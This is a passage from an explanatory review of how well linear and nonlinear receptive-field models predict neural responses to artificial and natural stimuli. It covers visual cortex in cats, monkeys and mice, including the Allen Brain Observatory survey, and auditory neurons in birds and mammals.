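The other 30 neurons showed no significant difference. For one simple cell, whose response depends on phase, the linear model explained 29% of the variance and the Fourier power model 14%. The Fourier power model ignores phase, but it could still partly predict the cell's responses, probably because the cell has a threshold. The cell fires strongly when the stripes are in the right place, but its firing rate can't fall below zero when they are in the wrong place. Its response to a grating of the right orientation is therefore positive when averaged over all positions.

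The 40% figure is an extrapolation to unlimited data, based on how accuracy grew with the amount of recording. If $\rho^2$ is the share of variance explained after correcting for noise in the test responses, $T$ the number of samples used for fitting, and $B$ a constant for each neuron, their rule is

$$\frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{1}{\rho^2_{\text{ideal}}} + \frac{B}{T}$$

The cell mentioned earlier scored 18% with 11,000 samples, against a limit of 25%. Doubling the samples would raise its score only to about 21%, and reaching 24% would take more than nine times the original number. The limit is hard to check directly, and the rule could be fitted reliably only in the 49 neurons with more than 2,000 samples.

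Still, the average Fourier power model would leave 60% of the repeatable response unexplained even with unlimited data. David and Gallant suggest that it misses several things, including the drop in a neuron's sensitivity at high contrast and the effects of the area around the receptive field. They also point out that their test was stricter than most, since few earlier studies had kept separate data for testing or used natural stimuli.

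### What carries over between stimuli

Predicting a neuron's response at each moment is a demanding test. Another test is whether natural images and gratings yield the same preferences, and for simple cells they largely do.

Smyth, Willmore and colleagues (2003), in *The Receptive-Field Organization of Simple Cells in Primary Visual Cortex of Ferrets*, flashed photographs at anaesthetised ferrets and averaged the photographs that made each simple cell fire. This average predicted the cell's preferred grating orientation, with a correlation of 0.91 across cells, but not its preferred spatial frequency.

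The power spectrum of the photographs can explain this. For a linear cell, the average image contains each spatial frequency $f$ in proportion to the cell's sensitivity multiplied by the power in the photographs, which falls roughly as $1/f^2$. Suppose the sensitivity is $f^4e^{-2f}$, which peaks at 2 cycles per degree. Multiplying by $1/f^2$ gives $f^2e^{-2f}$, which peaks at 1 cycle per degree, so the average would suggest stripes twice as wide as the ones the cell prefers. The average still shows the cell's preferred orientation because photographs have broadly similar power at all orientations.

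Smyth and colleagues then corrected for these correlations. The corrected maps predicted preferred orientation with a correlation of 0.96 and preferred spatial frequency with 0.89, and also predicted how sharply many of the cells were tuned. The earlier failure on spatial frequency was therefore an error in the estimate, and the cells' preferences were mostly the same for photographs and gratings. But when they used the maps to predict responses to the photographs, they found that a cell's preferences were not enough to predict how much it would fire. Strong inputs had a disproportionately large effect, and stimuli outside the receptive field and outside the cell's normal tuning also affected the response.

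How well a map applies to other stimuli also depends on the cell's layer in V1. Physiologists at New York University mapped macaque neurons twice, once with small bright and dark spots in random positions and once with a rapid, random series of large gratings. The two maps agreed in layer 4C, where signals from the eye enter V1, but often looked very different in layers 2/3, which are closer to the surface and get most of their input from other cortical cells. In many layer 2/3 cells, the grating map had several long, parallel regions, while the spot map had a single, rounder one. The grating maps also better predicted the orientation a cell preferred in drifting gratings.

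A linear-nonlinear model has one filter per neuron, so it predicts similar receptive-field maps from any two stimulus ensembles, provided that the estimates are sound. This prediction holds in layer 4C but fails a fraction of a millimetre above it. Recordings from layer 4C alone would have given little reason to doubt the model.

Talebi and Baker (2012), in *Natural versus Synthetic Stimuli for Estimating Receptive Field Models*, tested which type of stimulus produces the model that generalizes best. They recorded simple-type cells in area 18 of the cat, which borders V1, while presenting white noise, short bars and photographs. For each cell, they fitted a separate model to the responses to each stimulus type, then used each model to predict the responses to all three types and the cell's tuning for gratings.

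White noise often drove the cells so weakly that the fitted receptive fields were mostly noise. Bars and photographs both gave clear receptive fields. The models fitted to photographs were the best at predicting responses to other stimulus sets, and they predicted grating tuning well.

Photographs may contain something that the other patterns lack, or they may just be better at making these cells fire, in which case a well-chosen artificial pattern could work as well. The good performance of short bars gives some support to the second explanation. The practical advice for an experimenter with an hour of recording time is the same in both cases.

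Almasi, Meffin and colleagues (2020), in *How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of cells*, compared responses in cat V1 to white noise and natural scenes with the same overall contrast, using a model that allows each neuron several filters. The model recovered some filters from responses to natural scenes that it had missed with white noise. For the neurons with these filters, the white-noise description was incomplete rather than wrong, because some of what they could do did not appear in the responses to white noise.

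### Predicting single spikes

Haslinger, Pipa and colleagues (2012) found in *Context Matters* that natural films accounted for a median of only 3% of the spiking of responsive V1 neurons in awake macaques, compared with 10% for gratings and 7% for moving bars. These figures are not directly comparable with the 40% figure because they measure something else.

Haslinger and colleagues didn't fit a receptive field at all. For each neuron, they estimated how the firing rate rose and fell over the course of a film, from many repeats of that film. They then asked how much this helped to predict whether the neuron would spike in each millisecond of a single showing. Their score, called pseudo R-squared, compares the probability $L$ that a model gives to the observed spikes with the probability given by a model whose rate is constant:

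$$R^2_{\text{pseudo}} = 1 - \frac{\ln L_{\text{model}}}{\ln L_{\text{constant}}}$$

Even perfect models score low on this scale. If a neuron fired at 5 spikes per second half of the time and at 35 the rest of the time, with the exact spike times random, a model that gave the true rate at every moment would score only about 7%. In the real data, the same estimated rates that scored poorly on single spikes captured 92% of the explainable variance in the average response to held-out showings.

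So the 3% is not evidence that a tuning model has failed. The difference between 3% and 10% does show that gratings controlled the neurons' firing more tightly than films did, but some of it comes from the choice of stimuli, because the experimenters had picked stripe widths and speeds that drove the cells well. The experimenters conclude that activity within the cortical network is the dominant influence on V1 neurons during natural viewing. That may be right, but the low score can't establish it, because randomness from any source would lower it just as much.

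In another part of the experiment, the researchers kept the film inside the receptive field unchanged and altered only its surroundings. In one version they masked the surroundings. In another they played them backwards, which kept their overall brightness and contrast but broke their relation to the centre.

For the median neuron, masking changed the firing rate significantly during 23% of the film, and reversing the surroundings did so during 19%. At a 95% confidence level, about 5% would be expected by chance. The average rate over the whole film hardly changed, because the surroundings raised firing at some moments and lowered it at others. A model whose input stops at the edge of the receptive field must predict identical responses to all three versions, so it would fail on these films even if its filter and output curve were perfect inside that edge. The exact edge is hard to find,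 though, so some of what was treated as surroundings may have been inside the true field, or the reverse.

### Are natural scenes special?

A model that works on gratings but fails on films might fail because of something specific to natural scenes, or because it fails on any stimulus that differs enough from gratings. Victor, Mechler and colleagues (2005) set out to separate these possibilities in *Responses of V1 Neurons to Two-Dimensional Hermite Functions*, using stimuli that were neither gratings nor natural scenes.

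Two-dimensional Hermite functions are small patterns that fade out towards the edges. Each is a polynomial in horizontal position $x$ and vertical position $y$, multiplied by a bell-shaped envelope. Victor and colleagues used a Cartesian set, which looks like patches of grating and checkerboard, and a polar set, which looks like rings and dartboards. The two sets match in contrast, size and spatial frequencies, and differ only in their two-dimensional shapes.

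The useful property is that every pattern in one set is a weighted sum of patterns in the other. For example, let $V$ be a Cartesian pattern with three vertical stripes, $H$ the same pattern turned on its side, and $P$ a polar pattern with a central spot and a ring around it. With the right choice of sign,

$$P = \frac{V + H}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A linear neuron that responds with 10 to $V$ and 0 to $H$ must therefore respond with about 7 to $P$. More generally, an experimenter can reconstruct a linear neuron's receptive field from either set and must get the same receptive field. If the two results differ, the reason can't be that one set had more contrast or finer detail.

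Victor and colleagues isolated 63 units in anaesthetised cats and macaques, of which 51 responded to the patterns. In 37 of the 51, the reconstructed receptive field depended on which set of patterns they used. The overall size of the response changed in 21 units, the apparent shape of the field in 28, and both in 12. The 37 units included both simple and complex cells and came from all depths of the cortex. Victor and colleagues argue from the mathematics of the patterns that a curve applied to a linear filter's output can't explain the changes, and that many versions of the standard complex-cell model can't either.

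This is strong evidence that simple V1 models can fail even without natural scenes. The disagreement between spots and gratings in layers 2/3 supports the same conclusion. *Contextual modulation of V1 receptive fields depends on their spatial symmetry* (Sharpee and Victor, 2008) later showed that the change between two such matched ensembles depends on the symmetry of the cell's receptive field, so it isn't just scatter.

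Felsen and colleagues (2005) found that complex cells in cat V1 were markedly more sensitive to the features they represent when those features appeared in natural images than in random patterns, while simple cells were not. They had first identified each cell's features from its responses to natural images.

Next they built artificial images that shared either the power spectrum of natural images or their phases, which determine where edges and contours fall. The cells became more sensitive when the images had natural phases, but not when they had the natural power spectrum. Adjusting white noise to match a photograph's spectrum would therefore not reproduce the effect, but an experimenter can reproduce it by giving a synthetic image natural phases.

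The two findings are compatible. The usual models leave out interactions between different parts of an image, and many kinds of stimulus, including natural scenes, can expose the omission. The failure on films matters because natural scenes are what the animal has to see, even if it is the same kind of failure as the one on dartboards.

### The estimate that 85% of V1 is not understood

Olshausen and David Field estimated that physiologists had adequately sampled about 40% of the neurons in V1, and that models of those neurons could explain 30% to 40% of the response variance under natural conditions. Multiplying the two shares gives 12% to 16%, so about 85% of what V1 does remains unexplained.

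The 40% is what remains after subtracting the neurons that electrodes tend to miss. Olshausen estimates that 5–10% of neurons have electrical signals too small to pick up, another 5–10% don't seem to respond to visual stimuli, and 50–60% fire too rarely for experimenters to notice. These groups add up to 60–80%, which leaves 20–40%. Olshausen calls the 40% generous, even allowing for overlap between the groups.

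The largest of these shares is also the least certain. No one had counted the quiet neurons, so the estimate relies on an assumed distribution of firing rates. If rates follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$, the share of neurons that fire more slowly than some cutoff $c$ is $1 - e^{-c/m}$. A cutoff of 0.8 spikes per second excludes 55% of neurons if the mean is 1 and 18% if it is 4. Olshausen's slides plot both distributions. The one with the higher mean would raise the sampled share to about two thirds and the final product to roughly 23%.

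The multiplication also counts every unrecorded neuron as not understood at all. Some of the quiet neurons may be ordinary orientation-selective cells whose best stimulus was never shown, in which case existing models would describe them about as well as the recorded ones. They could equally be stranger than the recorded ones, which would make 85% too low.

A deeper objection is that explained variance measures how well a model predicts, and a model can predict badly while being right about the mechanism. For example, a researcher might know that stimuli around the receptive field adjust a cell's sensitivity but lack the data to fit that adjustment. A large enough model may also predict a neuron's responses without anyone learning how the neuron works. Olshausen and Field's figure is best read as a rough estimate of how much of V1's activity in natural vision was unpredictable in 2004. It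 was useful at the time because the success of gratings had made V1 look nearly solved. Their argument that researchers tend to publish the cases where a theory works is harder to dismiss than their calculation.

### Deep networks as models of V1

Since then, prediction has improved mainly through deep convolutional networks. These apply small filters across the whole image, pass the results through a fixed nonlinear function, and repeat this over several layers. A weighted sum of the last layer's outputs then predicts each neuron's response. Such a network includes the linear model and something close to the Fourier power model as special cases, and it can learn interactions that neither allows.

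In 2019, a group in Tübingen and Houston used such networks to predict the responses of macaque V1 neurons to natural images, and accounted for about half of the explainable variance. A network that had first learned to recognise objects in photographs did about as well as one trained only on the neurons' responses, and both predicted the responses better than the older models. The improvement over the earlier 40% is modest, and the two figures aren't directly comparable. The older one is for films and assumes unlimited data, while the newer one is what the fitted networks achieved on briefly flashed still images.

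*A Large Dataset of Macaque V1 Responses to Natural Images Revealed Complexity* (2024) reports the responses of 1,689 macaque neurons to between 30,000 and 50,000 natural images. Networks fitted to these responses predicted them more accurately than earlier models, and the fitted receptive fields were much more complex than oriented stripes. Some cells appeared tuned to curves, textures or eye-like patterns. Testing with white noise did not reveal this complexity.

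A label such as "eyes" for a V1 cell raises the same doubts as "bug" did for the frog's retina, because the cell's receptive field is small, and an eye seen through a small window is mostly a dark disc on a light background. The evidence that the old description was too simple is stronger than the evidence for any of the new labels.

Olshausen and Field multiplied the share of V1 neurons sampled (40%) by the share of response variance explained (30–40%) to estimate that about 15% of V1 was understood. If the explained variance rises to 50% and the sampled share stays the same, the estimate rises to 20%. Even that small increase assumes that a network with many thousands of weights counts as an understanding of the cell it predicts.

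## The Allen Institute's survey of mouse visual cortex

Traditionally, a physiologist recording from visual cortex lowers an electrode until a cell responds to a bar or a grating. The physiologist then adjusts the angle, width, speed and position of the stripes until the cell fires as strongly as possible, before measuring its tuning. De Vries, Siegle and Koch (2023), in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, note that much of the foundational work on vision used stimuli tuned by hand to individual neurons, usually in one brain area at a time. De Vries (2020), in *A Large-scale Standardized Physiological Pipeline Reveals Functional Organization*, states the assumption behind such work, that responses to gratings capture the key features of a neuron and any deviations are fairly minor.

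This way of choosing neurons can make the assumption look true when it isn't. Suppose that only 10% of neurons fit the textbook description, and that all of these respond when the physiologist first tries a grating. Suppose that 5% of the other neurons respond too. The textbook neurons then make up

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} \approx 69\%$$

of the cells the physiologist goes on to study. Nobody has done anything dishonest, but a small minority of the cortex now supplies most of the data.

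### The same stimuli for every mouse

To avoid this, researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle recorded whatever neurons they could find and showed every mouse the same stimuli, with no particular hypothesis to test. In July 2016, they began releasing the data from the project, called the Allen Brain Observatory, for other laboratories to use.

The researchers mainly used two-photon calcium imaging. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, and the mice's neurons made a protein that glows more brightly when calcium binds to it. A microscope can then film hundreds of neurons at once. The mice were awake and free to run on a disk while their heads were held still.

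| Stimulus | What varied | Presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting gratings | 8 directions, 5 speeds | 2 seconds, 15 times each |
| Static gratings | 6 orientations, 5 stripe widths, 4 positions of the stripes | A quarter of a second, about 50 times each |
| Sparse noise | Positions of a few light and dark spots on grey | Brief flashes |
| Photographs | 118 images | A quarter of a second, about 50 times each |
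| Films | Clips from *Touch of Evil*, a black-and-white thriller of 1958 | 10 times in a session |

The researchers also recorded activity while the screen was plain grey.

By 2023, according to de Vries and colleagues, the imaging dataset contained recordings of over 63,000 neurons from six areas of visual cortex, four cortical layers and 14 genetically modified lines of mice. A parallel dataset, released in October 2019, was recorded with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon electrodes with hundreds of recording sites. It contains over 40,000 units from the same six areas and several deeper parts of the brain.

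The main paper on the imaging data, published in 2020, used a slightly smaller sample of nearly 60,000 neurons from 243 mice and 12 lines.

### Sorting neurons by what they respond to

In the 2020 paper, the researchers first converted each neuron's glow into discrete events, which stand in for bursts of spikes. They then gave the neuron a reliability score for each type of stimulus. For drifting gratings, for example, they found the direction and speed that drove the neuron most, then calculated the share of trials with that grating on which its activity rose clearly above its usual level. A neuron that responded on 6 of the 15 trials would score 40%. They counted a neuron as responsive to a stimulus type if it scored 25% or more.

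A neuron that fires at random can pass this test because the score uses only the neuron's best condition, and the chance of passing by luck depends on the stimulus. Suppose such a neuron appears to respond on 5% of trials. Its chance of reaching 25% is about half a percent for any one drifting grating, but about 20% for at least one of the 40 gratings. For a film shown ten times, with perhaps 60 separate moments that could count as responses, the chance is about 50%. For photographs it is close to zero, because a neuron is much less likely to reach 25% by luck over 50 repeats.

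Besides using the cutoff, the researchers described each neuron by four scores, one each for drifting gratings, static gratings, photographs and films, and used a clustering algorithm to group neurons with similar scores. They then merged these groups into classes according to which stimuli the neurons responded to reliably. Clustering compares neurons with each other on the same stimuli, which removes much of the problem with chance.

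The largest class, about a third of the neurons, didn't respond reliably to any of the four kinds of stimulus. This class was larger in the areas beyond V1. Most of the other neurons responded to only some of the stimuli, such as films and drifting gratings, or films and photographs. About a tenth of all the neurons responded to all four, as one might expect from a cell with a simple preference for edges of one orientation.

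A neuron can respond to only some of the stimuli and still fit a standard model. For example, a linear-nonlinear neuron whose filter is tuned to motion may respond well to drifting gratings and films but not to static gratings and photographs, which hardly move. Technology Networks' popular account of the result, *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*, therefore goes too far in treating nine in ten neurons as contradicting the textbook model.

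As a more direct test, the 2020 paper examines whether a standard model predicts the responses. The model is built from wavelets, which are small patches of grating at many positions, orientations and sizes. It can use each wavelet's output directly or squared, so it covers both simple and complex cells. The researchers fitted it separately to natural stimuli (photographs and films) and artificial ones (gratings and noise), using only neurons they had tracked through all three imaging sessions.

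The model did better on natural stimuli than on artificial ones, but it predicted most neurons' responses poorly on both. It did best for the class of neurons that responded to all the stimuli. These results are better evidence against the textbook account than the class sizes are, because the model could have explained why a neuron responds to one stimulus and not another. It's still unclear how much of the poor prediction comes from the model and how much from noise in the recordings.

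### Why a neuron might seem not to respond

The class of neurons that showed no response to any of the stimuli is the hardest to interpret. A neuron may be in this class because it doesn't respond to visual input, because it responds to something the researchers didn't show, or because the experiment failed to detect its response.

The drifting gratings had only one stripe width, 0.04 cycles per degree, or one pair of light and dark stripes every 25°. A neuron might prefer stripes a quarter as wide, with a response that falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of one octave (a doubling or halving of the width). The survey's stripes are two octaves from that preferred width, so the neuron's response to them would be $e^{-2^2/2}$, or about 14%, of its maximum. A physiologist tuning the grating by hand would have found the right width within minutes. The static gratings covered five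 widths, but this helps only with neurons that respond to stationary stripes.

Experimenters who tune stimuli by hand therefore find responses that a fixed stimulus set misses, but they also pass over neurons that a fixed set would reveal. Both effects contribute to the difference between the survey and older work, and the survey alone isn't enough to separate them.

Newer experiments show how much the share of responding neurons depends on the stimulus. Balla, Nabbefeld and colleagues (2025), in *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception*, imaged mouse V1 while showing drifting textures that looked like streaky clouds. The textures had the same average orientation and average fineness of detail but differed in their spread of orientations. With a spread of 5°, much like a grating, 11% of neurons responded. The share rose to 15% at 25° and to 21% at 45°,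 which is close to the spread in natural images.

Balla and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the area around the receptive field. A neuron's response usually falls when a large pattern continues the same stripes beyond its receptive field, and a mixture of orientations weakens this suppression. A wider mix of orientations could also activate neurons with a wider mix of preferences, but that alone would not explain why neurons that responded to all three textures responded about 50% more strongly to the broad one. Widening the range of stripe widths had no clear effect on the number of responding neurons.

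So an experimenter can roughly double the share of responsive V1 neurons without showing natural images. Even so, 71% of the 4,892 neurons in the orientation experiment responded to none of the three textures, a much larger unresponsive share than in the Allen survey. The two experiments used different tests and different numbers of stimuli, and neither figure measures how many V1 neurons are visual.

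Li's recordings from the mouse superior colliculus show more clearly that a single stimulus can miss neurons. Flashing spots revealed a well-defined receptive field in only about 67% of the neurons that responded reliably to films. In one cluster, which responded strongly to a film of a running cat, the spots revealed a receptive field in just 10 of 54 neurons.

Running also affects whether a neuron passes the cutoff, because many neurons in mouse visual cortex respond more strongly while the mouse runs. Suppose a neuron responds to its best grating on 60% of trials when the mouse is running and on 10% when it's standing still. If the mouse runs for a quarter of the trials, the neuron responds on 22.5% of trials overall and falls below the cutoff, even though its receptive field may be ordinary. Arousal can have a similar effect even when the mouse is still.

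Repeating stimuli may also lower the score. De Vries and colleagues describe work by another group, who analyzed 2,365 neurons from the electrode dataset and found that seeing a grating once weakened a cortical neuron's response to the same orientation for up to eight trials, or 22 seconds. The survey needed many repeats to measure reliability, but they probably weakened some of the responses.

### What the electrodes found

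Calcium imaging measures firing indirectly. A single spike may change a neuron's fluorescence too little to detect, so a neuron that responds with one or two extra spikes can look unresponsive. Electrodes detect spikes directly, and they give a very different estimate of how many neurons respond to films.

Purandare and Mehta (2023), in *Mega-scale movie-fields in the mouse visuo-hippocampal network*, analysed electrode recordings from 24 of the Allen Institute's mice, which had watched a 30-second clip of *Touch of Evil* 60 times. They measured how unevenly each neuron's firing was spread over the clip and compared this with shuffled data. They counted a neuron as tuned if its unevenness was more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average, which should happen by chance for 2 or 3 neurons in 100.

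Of 6,785 neurons in visual cortex and in the part of the thalamus that passes signals from the eye to the cortex, 96.6% were tuned to the film. In V1 alone the figure was 97.3%. Purandare and Mehta say this is nearly double the share reported for classic stimuli, such as small patches of grating, in the same dataset. They also contrast it with the figure of about 40% that earlier calcium imaging work found for films.

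They warn against reading too much into the first comparison. The film showed a new frame roughly every 30 milliseconds, and each frame looked much like the one before it. The classic stimuli appeared in random order for 250 milliseconds each. The analysis methods also differed.

The measured share of tuned neurons also depends on the number of repeats, since more repeats can reveal weaker tuning. When Purandare and Mehta used only 20 of the 60 showings, the tuned share in visual areas fell slightly, to 92.4%. In the hippocampus, where responses were weaker, it fell from 33% to 18%.

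Purandare and Mehta suggest that the imaging figure in the second comparison may be lower because imaging misses spikes, but that is probably only part of the reason. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute compared the two datasets after converting the recorded spikes into the calcium signals they should have produced. The conversion brought the two methods closer together on how selective neurons were. But a larger share of neurons still responded in the electrode data, unless the researchers left out units with low activity or signs of contamination. They thought this difference more likely arose because electrodes favour active neurons and spike-sorting software sometimes merges two neurons into one.

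Merging two neurons into one unit can easily inflate the share that respond. If two neurons in three respond to a stimulus, then eight merged pairs in nine will contain at least one that does. Spike sorting is also uncertain. De Vries and colleagues describe a test in which six sorting programs processed the same session. Over 1,000 units were found by only one program, and just 73 were found by five or more. Simulations suggested that most of the units found by a single program were errors. The true share of neurons that respond to the film may well lie between the two methods' figures.

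Running doesn't explain the neurons' tuning to the film. The tuning remained when Purandare and Mehta analyzed only the periods when the mice stood still. It also stayed above chance when they split the data by pupil size, which tracks arousal. These checks don't rule out that running changes the size of a response.

Being tuned to a film is also a much weaker property than having a known preference. The average tuned V1 neuron fired more during about ten separate stretches of the clip, each typically lasting around a sixth of a second. The analysis doesn't identify what those stretches have in common. A neuron could count as tuned to the film even if no existing model predicts its responses, so the 96.6% figure doesn't contradict the poor predictions in the 2020 paper.

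The difference between stimuli was most extreme in the hippocampus, which is better known for memory and navigation. About a third of its neurons were tuned to the film, but in the same dataset hippocampal neurons did not encode patches of grating or drifting gratings. When the mice saw the film's frames in a fixed but scrambled order, only 4.4% of hippocampal neurons were tuned, which is close to chance, compared with 80.4% of neurons in the visual areas. Tests using only gratings or shuffled film frames would therefore have suggested that the hippocampus had almost no visual responses.

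### Mice, monkeys and Orson Welles

The Allen survey sampled mice, but most of the textbook picture comes from cats and monkeys. Mice see far less detail than monkeys, and their V1 lacks the orderly map of preferred orientations found in cats and monkeys. The 10% and 33% figures may be very different in a macaque. The survey therefore can't show that physiologists misjudged monkey V1 by a similar amount, and no study of monkeys has sampled as many neurons with one fixed set of stimuli.

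Michael Buice, a researcher on the 2020 paper, told Technology Networks that mouse vision could be "a completely different ballgame". He said the team wanted to learn how cortex computes in general, on the assumption that its basic operations are universal. That assumption may be right, but the survey doesn't test it.

The films and photographs have a related weakness, because they are natural for people but not for mice, which never encounter anything like the scenes in an Orson Welles thriller. They still contain the edges, shadows and slow changes that gratings and noise lack, so they can show that neurons respond differently to richer stimuli. But they can't show which unresponsive neurons would fire for something a mouse needs to see, such as an owl overhead.

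## Auditory receptive fields from synthetic sounds, birdsong and speech

White noise works well for mapping the auditory nerve, but it becomes less useful further into the brain. Escabi and Schreiner (2002) note that neurons at later stages respond to a limited range of sound patterns, and that white noise often inhibits them. Researchers therefore turned to richer synthetic sounds, such as random sequences of short tones (tone pips) and ripples, which are broadband sounds whose loudness rises and falls in waves across time and frequency. Others play recordings of birdsong, animal calls or speech. If a spectrotemporal receptive field (STRF) described a neuron completely, all of these sounds would give the same STRF for that neuron.

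### From a spectrogram to an STRF

A spectrogram shows how much sound there is in each frequency band at each moment. Theunissen, David and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating spatio-temporal receptive fields of auditory and visual neurons*, used 31 bands, each 250 Hz wide, and sampled them 1,000 times a second. The STRF has one weight for each band at each delay, and predicts the firing rate as

$$\hat r(t) = r_0 + \sum_{f}\sum_{\tau} h(\tau,f)\,s(t-\tau,f)$$

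Here $r_0$ is the neuron's average rate, $s(t-\tau,f)$ is how far the sound level in band $f$ was from its average at a time $\tau$ earlier, and $h(\tau,f)$ is the weight on that difference. A memory of 100 milliseconds requires 3,100 weights. They give the best linear approximation to the neuron's response for one stimulus ensemble, and *Understanding Auditory Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields and Their Changes with Input Statistics* (2011) includes that ensemble in the definition of the receptive field.

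Correlated bands distort the average spectrogram before a spike, just as correlated pixels distort the average image. In zebra finch song the bands are strongly correlated, because each syllable covers many frequencies at once. Take a neuron that responds only to band 1, with a weight of 1, and suppose that the levels in bands 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8. The average will then show a response to band 2 that is 80% as large as the real one. The standard correction removes it, with $C_{sr}$ for the stimulus-response correlations and $C_{ss}$ for the stimulus correlation matrix:

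$$h = C_{ss}^{-1}C_{sr} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The correction is harder to apply to real data. It in effect splits the sound into what the two bands do together, which has a power of 1.8, and the difference between them, which has a power of 0.2. It then divides the response to each part by that part's power. Since the bands rarely differ, the recording contains little information about how the neuron responds when they do, and dividing by 0.2 magnifies any error. Researchers therefore discard the parts of the sound with the least power, choosing the cutoff that gives the best predictions on held-out data.

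Discarding those parts can leave false structure. In the example, dropping the difference between the bands gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so a neuron that responds to one band appears to respond to both. Theunissen and colleagues saw the same blurring when they simulated a neuron tuned to one frequency at one instant. Song, speech and tone pips all lack the finest and fastest modulations, and all produced a smeared version of the true STRF.

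A simpler correction assumes, wrongly for song, that the correlation between two bands depends only on how far apart they are. In recordings from finches, it left the STRFs spread too widely over frequency and time, and the full correction always predicted responses better. The difference can be large. For one V1 cell in a monkey watching film, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.48 with no correction, 0.67 with the simpler one and 0.84 with the full one.

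### Song, tones and noise in the zebra finch

Theunissen first made this kind of comparison in 2000, with two colleagues, in neurons of the zebra finch auditory forebrain. Many neurons had very different STRFs for song and for random tone pips, even after correction. The STRFs from song predicted responses to song better than the STRFs from tones did.

In their 2001 paper, Theunissen and colleagues examine seven such neurons from three birds. The tone pips had the same power spectrum as song, and the same average durations and gaps as song syllables. The STRFs from the two sounds still differed clearly, which they attribute to nonlinear properties of the neurons, such as adaptation. That may be right, but the sounds weren't fully matched, because the tones had only weak correlations between frequency bands and so the correction had much less to remove. They also warn that STRFs can appear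 to differ because one sound covers a wider range of modulations than another.

Woolley, Gill and Theunissen (2006), in *Stimulus-Dependent Auditory Tuning Results in Synchronous Population Coding of Vocalizations*, controlled for more of the differences between sounds. They recorded from the finch midbrain and compared responses to song with responses to noise that matched it in frequency range, power and the limits of its modulations. They also balanced the STRF calculations between the two sounds, so that one STRF wouldn't be blurrier just because its sound had less power in some direction. Tuning still depended on the sound. The neurons' tuning was more alike during song than during noise, so they tended to fire together during song. An experimenter who tested them only with noise would overestimate how much their responses to song differ from one another.

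### STRFs in mammalian auditory cortex

STRFs seem to work less well in mammals than in birds. *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz, 2012) lists average correlations between 0.37 and 0.69 from studies of the bird forebrain. For mammalian auditory cortex, it cites Sahani and Linden, whose STRFs captured between 18% and 40% of the stimulus-related power in responses to random chords. It also cites a 2004 experiment by Christian Machens, Michael Wehr and Anthony Zador, in which STRFs captured only 11% of the response power for natural sounds.

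Machens's group recorded the voltage inside rat neurons rather than their spikes. This rules out the simplest explanation for the failures of the spectrotemporal receptive field (STRF), which is that the neuron adds up its inputs linearly and only the spike threshold makes the predictions inaccurate. Accuracy also varied widely around the average. The STRFs predicted responses to some natural sounds well and failed completely on others.

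Laudanski and colleagues recorded 92 neurons in anaesthetised guinea pigs, all with reliable tuning for pure tones. They played nine recordings of guinea pig calls and nine ripple sounds, 20 times each. The two sets matched in average spectrum, power and range of modulations. Both sets gave a usable STRF for 42 neurons. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual responses for these neurons.

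| STRF fitted to | Predicting calls | Predicting ripples |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Ripples | 0.12 | 0.17 |

For both calls and ripples, the correlation fell by more than half when the STRF came from the other kind of sound. The STRFs also differed in shape, with an average similarity of 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The best frequency from ripples usually matched the one from pure tones, but the best frequency from calls did not. A physiologist who compared only tones and ripples would therefore have concluded that the tuning was stable.

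Some of the disagreement could come from short recordings or imperfect correction, so Laudanski and colleagues simulated 42 linear neurons with similar firing rates and analysed them in the same way. The simulated STRFs had an average similarity of 0.62, so the method introduces errors, but not nearly enough to explain a similarity as low as 0.15. The higher score for calls in the table (0.30 against 0.17) is weak evidence that the cortex is specialised for them, because the simulated neurons, which had no such specialisation, also scored higher for calls (0.37) than for ripples (0.26).

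Unreliable neurons don't fully explain the low scores either. When Laudanski and colleagues split the 20 repeats of a call into two halves, the average responses in the two halves had a correlation of 0.55. They treat this as the score that a perfect model should reach, but a perfect prediction contains no noise of its own, so if the two averages are equally noisy, its correlation with either one would be $\sqrt{0.55} \approx 0.74$. The average scores across all the neurons with usable STRFs, 0.29 for calls and 0.19 for ripples, therefore correspond to roughly 15% and 7% of the explainable variance.

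However, *Stimulus-invariant processing and spectrotemporal reverse correlation in primary auditory cortex* reports that different synthetic sounds gave very similar STRFs in ferrets, and calls the STRF a robust description of the cell. These sounds were all built from ripples and have a lot in common, so comparing their STRFs is an easier test than comparing STRFs from ripples with STRFs from calls.

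### Speech, ripples and tired synapses

David, Mesgarani and colleagues (2009), in *Rapid synaptic depression explains nonlinear modulation of spectro-temporal tuning*, compared STRFs measured with speech and with ripple noise in ferrets. In about a third of the neurons, the two STRFs differed significantly, mostly in the timing of inhibition or the overall strength of the response. Hybrid sounds that combined features of speech and ripples helped show that most of the change came from the coarse timing of speech, its pattern of bursts and gaps.

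Their explanation is that a synapse has less transmitter left to release just after it has been active. If each burst of sound uses up half of what is available, three bursts in quick succession have effects of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, while a burst after a long pause has an effect of 1 again. The synapse can recover during the pauses in speech, but continuous ripple noise has few pauses.

A linear fit has no term for a tired synapse. What it can represent is that sound a little earlier tends to go with a weaker response now, and it does so with a negative weight at a longer delay. The STRF then seems to show inhibition, even if no inhibitory neuron is involved. In simulations, this one mechanism reproduced the differences between the STRFs for speech and ripples. Other mechanisms may contribute too, such as *Contrast Gain Control in Auditory Cortex*, in which neurons become less sensitive when sound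 levels vary more widely. (The guinea pig calls did vary more than the ripples, with a contrast of 0.69 against 0.45.)

### The noise behind a bird chirp

In 2002 Israel Nelken and two colleagues tried a more direct approach with anaesthetised cats, which didn't require fitting an STRF. They started with field recordings of bird chirps and simplified them in steps. First they removed the sounds before and after the chirp, then the background noise during it. Finally they replaced the chirp with an artificial one that followed almost the same path in frequency but kept a constant loudness.

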